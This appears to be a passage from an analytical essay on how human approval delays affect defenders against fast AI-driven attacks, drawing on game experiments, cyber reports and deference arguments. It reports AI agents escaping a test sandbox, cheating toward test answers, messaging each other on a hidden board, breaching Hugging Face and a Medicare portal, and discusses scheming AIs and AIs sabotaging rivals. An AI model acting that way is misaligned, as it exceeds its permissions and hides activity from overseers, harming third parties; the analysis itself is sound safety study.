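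The table may overstate how many extra barriers approval requires, because it assumes that approval time varies as randomly as detection time. If the engineer always takes ten minutes, disconnection always takes two, and only detection varies, the hospital has to discover the intruder at least twelve minutes before the intruder reaches the backups. Against the slower rival, seven barriers are then enough for one attack and seventeen for a million, only two or three more than the hospital would need without approval. An unpredictable wait is therefore much worse than a steady wait with the same average. The single-reviewer queue with random arrivals produces unpredictable waits, which is another reason to keep the reviewer's workload low.

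A lead can't always make up for a fixed wait. With three barriers, the attack takes twelve minutes, and the intruder always wins, even if the AI detects the attack immediately.

Attackers who learn are harder to stop. In another version of the model, Lohn assumes that a defense stays broken for an attacker who has beaten it once, and that defenders may detect the attacker at each attempt. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of beating a defense and a 5 percent chance of being detected. The chance that anyone gets through is still below 5 percent, because an attacker needs about 285 attempts and will almost certainly be detected first. Doubling the number of defenses cuts the chance to about one in a hundred million.

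This version counts attempts instead of minutes and removes an attacker as soon as the defender detects it. But if the hospital has to wait ten minutes for approval, an attacker that makes one attempt a minute gets ten extra attempts, and one that makes thirty a minute gets three hundred, enough to finish the whole attack after being detected.

It's unclear how much AI will speed up real attacks. Lohn notes that computers already scan networks automatically, that stolen files can't move faster than the connection allows, and that a hard drive encrypts at the same speed whether a human or an AI gives the command. Attackers also often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. An AI might save more time on the thinking between these steps, so τ could fall a lot for some defenses and hardly at all for others.

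### Skill against delay in games

Researchers have tested how far skill makes up for slowness mostly in video games, where they can delay a player on purpose. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that its agents reacted in 33 milliseconds in *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fast fighting game, while humans took more than 200. When the researchers delayed the agents' actions, performance dropped sharply when the delay reached around six to ten frames, or 100 to 170 milliseconds.

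In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to a third of a second. Longer delays led to significantly lower scores in five of the games and mixed results in the sixth. A delayed agent doesn't know what the situation will be when its move takes effect, so they gave their *Smash Bros.* agents a neural network to predict it.

The agents then played Professor Pro, who ranked first in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. At a delay of 12 frames (200 milliseconds), an agent without prediction lost all six games, while one with prediction won three and lost five. At 14 frames, an agent with prediction won two and lost five. The agent without prediction had trained for a week and the one that won three games had trained for only three days, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. These are very few games, but they suggest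 that better prediction can recover part of the performance lost to a delay.

The hospital's AI could similarly ask the engineer to approve a plan for the servers that the intruder will probably have reached by the time she answers, instead of the twelve the intruder has reached now. But intruders can change their behavior to defeat a prediction. Firoiu and colleagues' model treated the opponent as part of the environment and didn't account for what a clever opponent would do next.

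The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how it played under limits meant to make the contest fair to humans. It could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and each action took effect about 110 milliseconds after the observation it was based on. It also chose in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes after several seconds, so it could react late to a surprise. It played anonymously on the public ladder, with 30 final games as each of the game's three races, and was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

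AlphaStar's peak action rate was well below that of human players, so it won with fewer moves. But humans need about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, so AlphaStar wasn't facing a much faster opponent. In a separate experiment, lowering its action limit significantly reduced its performance. An outside expert quoted by Garisto (2019) called it the strongest StarCraft AI so far but said it was not close to world-champion level.

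Newer experiments use language models, which can take seconds to answer. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models played *Street Fighter* and traded in a simulated stock market. In the fighting game, agents that responded 20 percent faster consistently beat slower ones. Smaller or more compressed models gained speed and won more often up to a point, after which they made too many bad moves. Trading needed both speed and good decisions. The researchers designed the simulated exchange to give faster agents better prices, so some of the value of speed came from that rule.

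*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of delay cancelling out skill. It compares GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. In Mario, for example, the character has usually hit the enemy by the time GPT-6.1-sol responds.

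In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that skill made up for delay in a four-player shooting game. Gemini-3.1 Pro took a median of 3.2 seconds to respond, while two small models took less than a tenth of a second. In the mode where the last survivor wins, Gemini's score fell from 0.82 to 0.54 when the game no longer paused for its responses, still well above the small models' 0.12 and 0.11. But the small models had very little skill to begin with, scoring 0.14 in a separate tournament where a player making random moves scored 0.12. So we can't infer much from this result about how Gemini would do against a fast opponent that is nearly as good.

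In the same game's cooperative mode, where the players collect coins while turrets shoot at them, Gemini's score fell from 0.78 to 0.04. A simple bot with hand-written rules scored 0.34 at full speed. When Wang and colleagues added memory and extra reasoning steps to Gemini, it did better in the version that waited but worse in the fastest version. Human approval could likewise make each decision better but too late to be useful.

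### Using the lead before the game starts

A slow but capable AI can help a fast one if it does its thinking beforehand. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections while the game was paused, and write short instructions for Jev. They kept new instructions only if these improved scores on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, and Jev never had to wait for the slower model during a game. The same instructions also raised the average scores of three other models.

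The practice seems to have helped. After one round, instructions written only from records of past failures gave an average score of 13.08, slightly below the starting score. Adding practice for both the slow teacher and the fast student raised the average to 19.35. The variants didn't get equal amounts of practice, so we can't tell exactly how much each part contributed.

*Program Distillation* (2026) goes further by turning a strong model's skill into programs that run without the model. It argues that a program can be both fast and good if the compute-intensive thinking happens before it runs. This is one way for a defender to turn lead time into faster reactions. People could also review such instructions or programs without a deadline, so they are candidates for advance approval.

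A slow planner helps with only some tasks. *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) connected a slow model, which takes about 1.5 seconds to think, to a fast one that reacts in milliseconds. Across seven Atari games and a driving simulation, the connection helped only where the slow model's advice already beat fast reactions alone. Slow planning would probably help the hospital more in deciding where to put its barriers than in deciding which of two servers to disconnect first.

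All of this is weak evidence about real defense. The rules of a game stay the same, so an AI can practice in the situations it will later face, and it can restart after every loss. AlphaStar trained for 44 days in a league of almost 900 versions of itself. A hospital can't let intruders repeatedly erase its backups to learn how they do it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work where actions are irreversible. Practicing on a simulated network would help, but only against attacks that someone had thought to simulate.

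A high average score is also not enough for a defender, since a hospital that repels nine intruders out of ten still loses its records. A real intruder can also learn how the defense works and try again, and Vinyals and colleagues say that their matches did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. No person approved the moves in any of these games. The delays came from computation, network connections or deliberate handicaps and lasted at most seconds, so we can't infer from these results how a strong AI would do if it had to wait ten minutes for an engineer's approval.

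### Harm that is over before anyone can answer

A person needs some minimum time to understand a case and decide. If the harm is complete before that time has passed, a better AI can't prevent it during the attack.

Suppose a missile flying at one kilometer per second appears over the horizon thirty kilometers from a ship. The captain has thirty seconds. If she needs a minute to approve a shot, the missile hits the ship even if the ship's interceptors never miss. Better software wouldn't reveal the missile sooner, because the horizon blocks the ship's radar. A radar aircraft could detect it from farther away, so a defender with a large lead might gain the extra minutes by sending one up the day before. But once the missile is in sight of the ship, the lead no longer helps unless somebody has already allowed the ship to fire automatically.

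Data theft is a similar case, but even good backups can't undo it. A gigabyte of patient records takes eight seconds to copy over a gigabit-per-second connection. The hospital could have limited large outgoing transfers to a megabit per second, which would stretch the theft to more than two hours and give the engineer plenty of time. Someone would have had to think of that limit beforehand, approve it, and accept that doctors would wait longer to send scans to other hospitals. Without the limit, the records will be gone before the engineer opens the alert, even if the AI detects the theft at once and has the right countermeasure ready.

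## What cyber defense in 2026 shows

Cyber defense is a better test than games because people have to make decisions during an attack, and computers record the time of most steps on both sides. In 2026 there were also two real intrusions by AI agents, with accounts of who noticed what and when.

### How fast attackers move

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, estimates in its yearly report, *M-Trends 2026*, that the mean time to exploit a software flaw fell to minus seven days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The count starts when a patch comes out, so attackers were, on average, using a flaw a week before defenders could install a fix, and even a hospital that approved every patch instantly would have been too late to stop those first attacks.

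But a few very early attacks can greatly lower a mean. If attackers exploit nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth flaw 88 days before it, the mean is also minus seven days. A hospital that installs patches within a day would be safe from attacks on nine of the ten. It would need to find the tenth flaw before attackers did, or have other barriers that hold when one fails.

Criminal groups often specialize, so that one group breaks in and hands its access to a second, which steals or encrypts the data. Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure doesn't measure how quickly an intruder spreads through a network. Kutscher says the time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

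Still, defenders no longer have most of a working day to deal with a minor-looking infection before a more dangerous group takes over. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority, which makes sense for each alert but lengthens the reviewer's queue of urgent cases.

Attackers can also be slow. The median *dwell time*, the time an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects it, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage it was 122 days. In 48 percent of Mandiant's investigations, the first evidence of the break-in came from outside the organization. If an intruder has been in the hospital's network for 14 days, the engineer's twenty minutes add about a tenth of a percent to that time.

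Mandiant sells incident response and sees only the break-ins it investigates, so its figures probably leave out many intrusions that a hospital's own staff stopped within an hour. Although Mandiant also sells AI-powered defense, Kutscher doesn't attribute the breaches of 2025 to AI, and says that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and organizational failures.

Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists several ways that approval slows defenders. Staff may need permission to stop a program, wipe an infected device or change the threshold of a spam filter. Patches also have to wait for a convenient moment. If users tolerate only one restart a day, a patch ready at nine in the morning may have to wait until night.

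Lohn thinks patching is often much slower than it needs to be, partly because defenders have to work out whether an update will break something. Better AI could test the update and give them confidence in it sooner. Here, a capability lead shortens the approval itself, because the person approving the update is waiting for evidence that a better AI can supply.

### A simulated network with nobody defending it

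The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take humans 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers ten attempts at a multi-step cyberattack by the model, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did three times, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

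About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would still succeed six or more times about 5 percent of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

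An attacker who can retry doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. At 60 percent per attempt, three attempts give about 94 percent.

We can't tell from these results how much time a defender would have. The 20 hours is an estimate for humans, and a model could take more or less time. AISI also gave the models network access at the start, included no active defenders, and didn't penalize the models for setting off alarms. In the layered-defense model, this is like setting the defender's rate of discovery to zero. A model that does well in these tests might set off so many alarms that a real hospital would catch it at the second step. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans new tests with monitoring and real-time response.

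The trend is still bad for a defender whose reviewers stay the same. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, though AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a new trend.

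### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be closed, but they got out and looked for the test answers.

OpenAI later published a technical report that dates the warning signs to May. By May 26, agents in the test environment had found a way onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent go online without permission and exchange notes with other agents on an improvised message board.

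On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a cyber test in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

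A second alarm came on July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal server. This time responders found that agents had administrator control of the server, and took it offline the same day. OpenAI spent two days fixing the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. On July 8, agents were online again. Responders had found the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand how much it mattered.

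OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to Saturday, July 11 through Monday, July 13. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents gained control of several groups of servers less than 13 hours after their first foothold in those systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), a consultancy's summary of Hugging Face's own report, counts about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, including 7,677 on July 11. At that day's average of about five actions a minute, the agents would have taken about a hundred more while an engineer spent twenty minutes deciding what to do.

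It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The agents' last action came on Monday afternoon (UTC), after the security team cut their network access, so the company would have detected the attack on Saturday. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Both could be true if software raised the first signals on Saturday and people understood them on Monday.

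noze's summary fits that explanation. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to study it. One person reading 17,600 actions at ten seconds each would need 49 hours. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It now advises defenders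 to choose and test such a model before they need one.

These refusals are also a kind of approval problem, since the defender needed permission and was blocked by another company's filter, while the attacking agents had no such restriction.

SANS, a security training organization, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies during its recovery, because its staff couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware.

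When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't know who was responsible, and neither did OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On July 19, another alarm led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity on the company's systems. Early on July 20, they closed the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Later that day they found Hugging Face passwords in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two during its own response, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same incident.

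OpenAI had about as large an advantage over the agents as any defender could have. It owned the machines, could switch the agents off, and could read their written reasoning, in which they were often explicit about cheating. After the incident, it ran an automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the attack, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. This check didn't measure how often the system would interrupt harmless work. But OpenAI already had a tool that could probably have raised the alarm, and it wasn't using that tool in the tests.

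### The Medicare portal

The other case began three weeks earlier, on June 18 (early June 19 in Australia). An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. The agent reached some non-public files, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened afterward, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On September 10, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, the company emailed Services Australia's public inbox for security tips.

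Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the delay at 84 days. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation so it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Some of this slowness may be company policy. Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases of misbehaving models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect a third party go on what the company calls its "Slow Track". OpenAI says it still intends to publish an initial notice of these cases as soon as possible.

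The government was slow as well. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and nobody noticed the email until the afternoon of September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The inbox also attracts hoaxes, so staff had to separate real warnings from false ones. After the weekend, on September 14, the security team began checking whether the flaw was real, and the agency told Australia's cyber intelligence service the next day. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until September 22. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

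The break-in seems to have taken about an hour. Nobody was watching, so even an engineer who could approve a countermeasure in one second wouldn't have stopped it.

### Waiting for approval or failing to notice

We can sort the delays in both cases by what people were doing at the time:

| Period | Length | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get online (by May 26) to the alarm on June 27 | About 32 days | One team saw signs, but no security response followed |
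| First alarm to shutdown on July 5 | 8 days | Staff investigated and decided not to stop the test |
| End of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's alarm on July 19 | 6 days | OpenAI didn't notice |
| That alarm to the first containment steps | About a day or less | Investigation and response |
| Medicare break-in to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 55 days | OpenAI didn't notice |
| OpenAI's record to its email | 29 days | OpenAI chose to investigate first |
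| Email to first reading | 36 hours | The agency didn't notice |
| First reading to notifying the cyber intelligence service | 4 days | A weekend, then checks |

The published accounts don't describe an AI with a countermeasure ready and waiting for human approval in any of these periods, so they show almost no oversight latency in the strict sense. Most of the time passed before anyone noticed the problem, and much of the rest passed while people decided what to do with information they already had.

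The events of June 27 come closest to an approval problem. People examined the activity within the day but made what now looks like the wrong decision. A faster approval process would have produced the same decision sooner. Stopping the test might not have been enough either, because OpenAI stopped its tests on July 5 and the agents were back online three days later.

Stopping a test is a good candidate for advance approval. OpenAI could have decided beforehand that any test stops automatically when its agents start moving through the network. Stopping is reversible and does little harm beyond having to run the test again. Even if only one such alarm in a hundred is serious, stopping is worthwhile on average when the harm it prevents in a serious case is more than 99 times the harm of a needless interruption. But a person should probably approve the restart, and only after learning what the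 agents had been doing.

The Hugging Face attack would also have left time for human approval if someone had noticed it early. If detection had taken one hour and disconnecting the servers another, the company could have spent about ten hours deciding and still have acted before the agents controlled several groups of servers. It might have lost some passwords by then, but it would have lost much less than it did.

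This margin could disappear. If a future attacker is ten times as fast, the 13 hours become 78 minutes. If detection takes an hour, 18 minutes remain, so the hospital engineer's 20-minute approval would come too late even if the servers disconnected instantly. The approval step matters more as attacks get faster and defenders get better at noticing them.

We can't tell from two incidents how common each kind of delay is, especially since both became famous because defenders failed. If a duty engineer woke up and stopped an AI agent in twenty minutes, it probably didn't make the news. Both incidents also involved OpenAI, so some of the delays may be specific to how it monitored its tests.

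### Giving defenders the strongest models first

A company that is ahead in AI can use its lead time to help defenders who patch at human speed. It gives them its strongest model before anyone else gets it, and they use it to find and repair flaws. Attackers get a similar model months later, when many of the flaws are gone.

Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that the company said the model was too powerful for general release and announced a cybersecurity program, Project Glasswing. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic put more than $100 million into an effort to secure the world's most critical software.

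The lead may have been short. Epoch AI notes that some skeptics point to GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On AISI's 32-step network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI published that result about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. If the hospital's engineers review forty repairs a day, they can review 1,400 in five weeks. But attackers don't necessarily get access to a model as soon as a second company has built it, so the useful lead could be longer than the gap between the two companies.

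To judge the program, we would need to know how many flaws defenders patched. The $100 million measures effort, and AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to *find* flaws. A flaw that is found but not patched can still be exploited, and a longer list of known flaws is dangerous if it leaks.

The benefit also depends on how many flaws are left. OpenAI fixed its internal server in early July, but on July 9, two days after the tests resumed, its agents got around the controls through a different flaw in the same software. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn observes that people keep discovering flaws at a rate consistent with an endless supply, although the supply is probably finite. If AI makes new flaws easy to find, he expects attackers to benefit more than defenders. If AI can eventually write provably secure software, the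 advantage could return to defenders.

Early access also helps only the defenders who get it. Hugging Face was responding to a real attack when commercial models refused its requests, and a small hospital is even less likely to be a trusted partner. Others can benefit if the partners fix widely used software, but each hospital still has to install the patch.

OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. The delay gives OpenAI time to improve its own controls and postpones when outside attackers could use the model, but it also leaves outside defenders without a new tool for finding flaws in the meantime.

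### Fear of a faster rival

Lohn argues more generally that whole cyber operations are much slower than their individual steps because people have to decide what they want, consider the consequences and get agreement. Lohn expects this to remain true as long as humans want to control the agents that work for them.

According to Lohn, the pace of operations depends more on brazenness and "willingness to delegate" than on technical ability. Delegation wouldn't remove every delay, since even a superhuman AI might have to find out what people want when they disagree or haven't said.

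A defender that believes its rival is about to hand decisions to AI may do the same for fear of falling behind. Lohn thinks this fear could speed up delegation more than real advances in AI do. Even if neither side has delegated anything yet, mutual suspicion can lead both to give up human approval when both would have preferred to keep it.

A capability lead could make this fear less urgent. A hospital with plenty of barriers and offline backups can let a rival act faster without speeding up to match. But the hospital has to know it is ahead, and a rival's real capabilities are hard to observe.

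Some of the organizations encouraging this fear stand to gain from it. Rapid7, which sells security products, argues that many detection and response procedures wrongly assume there will be time between the stages of an attack. SANS, which sells training, likewise says that most response plans assume an attacker that pauses and gets tired. Both criticisms fit the Hugging Face agents fairly well, but both organizations gain when customers decide that their current defenses are too slow. OpenAI, which sells AI, also calls for deeper use of it in defense.

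Even if they are right about speed, the two incidents don't support removing human approval in all cases. Both organizations could have gained time without letting an AI act without permission. Services Australia could have gained a day and a half by reading its email promptly, and OpenAI could have gained weeks by connecting what one team saw in May with what another saw in June.

Lohn himself suggests narrower changes, in which organizations delegate tactical decisions, such as whether to wipe an infected device, and write purchasing approvals that automatically cover new versions of an approved product. He warns that cutting such procedures brings technical, social and legal risks that may not always be acceptable, so some delay may remain however fast the AI becomes.

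## Defensive work that has to wait for human review

A defender gets the most from a lead by preparing before an attack, but people may have to review the preparations too. Suppose the hospital learns that in thirteen weeks criminals will have an AI that can defeat its login system. It decides to rebuild its network in twenty stages, each of which depends on the one before. Its AI can design a stage in an hour, but a committee that meets once a week has to approve each stage before the AI starts the next. The rebuild therefore takes twenty weeks, and the criminals have their AI seven weeks before it is finished.

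An AI ten times as fast would save eighteen hours. The committee could instead approve two stages at a time and finish in ten weeks, but it would have to understand twice as much at each meeting.

The leading AI developer could face a much larger version of this problem. Before a rival's dangerous system arrives, the developer might have to secure computers, prepare for biological attacks, negotiate with competitors and governments, and make sure its own defensive AI does what people want. Much of this work is harder to review than a network plan, because no quick test shows whether a negotiating strategy is wise or whether a theory about how AIs acquire their goals is correct.

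### The case for letting AIs get on with it

In a February 2026 Redwood Research essay on deference, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that a defender will eventually have to stop reviewing most of this work. As AIs improve, human labor becomes uncompetitive, and a project that involves a person in every decision falls behind projects that don't. The AIs could still ask people for advice or give them particular tasks, but after a while even that may be too slow.

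The defender has to keep up with its rivals, either by improving its own AI or by slowing theirs. A small lead may not be enough where attack is easier than defense. For example, a defender that is a month ahead in biology might design a vaccine before a rival designs the virus, but it would still have to make and distribute the doses.

Redwood Research guesses that AIs with the judgment of top human experts would be good enough for humans to defer to. These AIs wouldn't have to be perfect at the start, because they would work on making their successors more trustworthy. Redwood recommends deferring to AIs only a little above the minimum ability needed, since it expects smarter ones to be harder to align. A defender that follows this advice leaves part of its possible capability lead unused.

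The essay's main estimate is that, given a good start, such AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. It puts a question mark after the 90 percent, and no calculation supports the figure.

The 90 percent chance of success assumes a "good start," and the essay mostly sets aside the possibility that the AIs are *scheming*, or secretly working against the people who rely on them. But it also says that scheming is probably most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead. The 90 percent therefore leaves out what may be the largest danger for the kind of developer most likely to follow the plan. If a developer had only an even chance of a good start, good starts would account for about 45 percentage points of its overall chance of success.

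The defender also needs a lead longer than the one month. Redwood Research expects people to spend at least a few months beforehand working out how to defer safely. A developer with only a one-month lead would have no time for this unless it had done the work earlier or found a way to delay its rivals.

The AIs might need more than a month too, because they have to keep each new generation trustworthy, while a careless rival can skip that work. Suppose the rival needs one month to get from expert-level AI to far more dangerous AI. If the defender's AIs spend an hour on trustworthiness for every hour on new capabilities, they need two months to make the same progress, so the defender needs a one-month lead. If they spend ten hours on trustworthiness for every hour on capabilities, they need eleven months, so the defender needs a ten-month lead. Redwood Research thinks this extra work could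 be negligible or could be ten times the capability work.

The AIs could gain some time after they take over, for example by persuading governments to act, making deals with rivals or sabotaging them. They could also give other developers better safety methods. The initial lead then has to last only until these efforts start to work. However, sabotage could provoke the attack the defender fears.

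Redwood Research says that deferring in a hurry poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. It thinks full deference is probably the best available strategy if a developer is very short of time and can't get more, but it doesn't argue for that in the essay.

### Twenty-five years of work in three months

Later in 2026, a reader of the essay condensed its argument in a forum post and added numbers. In the post's example, a rival is three months away from AI that rapidly improves itself. To be ready, the leader needs breakthroughs in several fields, which might amount to 25 to 125 years of progress at the usual human pace. The leader therefore has to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people do.

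The calculation is

lead needed = workload / speed-up

where the workload is the time people would take and the speed-up is how many times faster the work goes with AI. The post's author guesses that people who review the work closely, with AI helping them check it, might achieve a speed-up of 10 but not 100.

| Work at the human pace | Lead needed at 10 times | Lead needed at 100 times | Lead needed at 500 times |
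|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 3 months | 9 days | 2 days |
| 25 years | 2.5 years | 3 months | 18 days |
| 125 years | 12.5 years | 15 months | 3 months |

With close review, even the smaller of the post's two workloads takes two and a half years. The leader in this argument is only one to twelve months ahead, so it would lose its lead before finishing the work.

All of these inputs are guesses. The post acknowledges that its ratio of between 100 and 500 doesn't come from any calculation, and that close review might be fast enough if the true ratio were 10, as in the first row of the table. Nobody has listed the breakthroughs the leader needs or estimated them one by one, and nobody knows how long a breakthrough in philosophy would take people. We have no good reason to rule out a ratio of 10, and the conclusion would change completely if that were the true figure.

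The three-month figure is uncertain too. If the leader had a year, it could finish 25 years of work at 25 times human speed. A government agreement could provide much more time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence by ten years. Finishing 25 years of work in that time would require 2.5 times human speed, and finishing 125 years of work would require 12.5 times. Close review would be fast enough for the smaller workload and nearly fast enough for the larger one.

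The post explains where a speed-up of 500 might come from. It assumes that AIs think 50 times as fast as people, that going from 1,000 human workers to 100,000 AI workers adds another factor of 10 to 20, and that working around the clock adds a factor of three. Together these multiply to between 1,500 and 3,000, before counting better coordination. The author may have used 500 to be cautious, or the factors may overlap, since the factor of 50 may already include some of the gain from never sleeping.

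In this estimate, a hundred times as many workers speed up the work by only a factor of 10 to 20, presumably because some tasks have to follow others and large groups are hard to coordinate. By the same rule, a compute lead that lets the defender run twice as many copies would speed up the work by only about 40 to 60 percent, even with no human review.

Redwood Research's one-month figure doesn't fit these workloads very well. In a month, AIs would do about eight years of work at 100 times human speed and about 42 years at 500 times. The essay also discusses AIs that work only 20 times as fast as people, and argues that the defender shouldn't build a smarter AI just to reach 500, because the months of human preparation take longer than the AI's work. That is true for a small workload, but 25 years of work takes fifteen months at 20 times human speed. For one month to be enough, the work has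 to be smaller than the post suggests, or the AIs have to be much faster or gain a lot of time along the way.

### The part that people still have to do

The post treats the speed-up with close review as a single number, but it depends on how much of the work people still have to do. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science that Redwood Research also uses, says that the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole job can go. If people do a share *h* of the work at their own pace and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then

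time needed = workload × (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

Suppose a workload would take people 25 years, and they still have to do a tenth of it themselves. If AI does the rest 50 times as fast as people, the work takes just under three years. At 500 times as fast, it takes about two and a half years. Making the AI ten times faster saves less than five months because the human part alone takes two and a half years.

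Cutting the human share helps much more. If people do 1 percent of the work instead of 10 percent, the slower AI finishes in about nine months and the faster one in less than four. To finish in three months with the faster AI, the defender must cut the human share to about 0.8 percent. A capability lead can therefore make up for slow review if the better AI also makes its work easier to check, for example by producing results that people can verify with a simple test.

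More reviewers would also shorten the human part. If the defender hired ten times as many, and they sped up the review about as much as extra workers speed up work in the post's estimate, the two and a half years of review would take roughly seven to ten months. This assumes that the defender can find ten times as many people who understand the subject.

If the AI works ahead while people review its earlier results, the defender saves the AI's working time, but people still need two and a half years to do their share of the work. If they reject an early result, the AI may have to redo everything it built on that result.

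*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes the same bottleneck in a draft plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company would stop making its AI generally smarter once the AI was capable enough to take over the safety work. Greenblatt and Larsen think that a smarter AI wouldn't produce more usable research, because the AI would have to wait until people understood enough to know that its research was correct. They would favor making the AI smarter if the company could reliably control it and get more useful work out of it.

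The roadmap also discusses speeding up the reviewers through *whole brain emulation*, which would mean running a copy of a human brain as software so that human-derived minds could work at AI speeds. It estimates, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years once powerful AIs exist, even with an enormous effort. A company with a lead of a few months couldn't wait that long.

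A defender can also make its deadline harder to meet by hesitating. If it has a twelve-month lead and 25 years of work to do, it needs a 25-fold speed-up. If it spends nine months preparing, it needs a 100-fold speed-up, and after eleven months it needs a 300-fold one. According to the forum post, a company in this position may feel forced to build a larger model to catch up, which takes more time and creates a new system that people have even less time to test.

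### What a mistaken handover would cost

The arithmetic measures only how quickly the defender can finish the work, and leaves out what happens if the AIs are untrustworthy. The post's author gives several reasons to doubt the conclusion.

Above all, a defender that hands over to untrustworthy AIs after one month loses the chance that something else would have removed the danger by the sixth month. The rival might have suffered a setback, the two sides might have reached an agreement, or a government might have stepped in. A calculation that counts a disaster in the first month as no worse than one in the sixth leaves out that chance.

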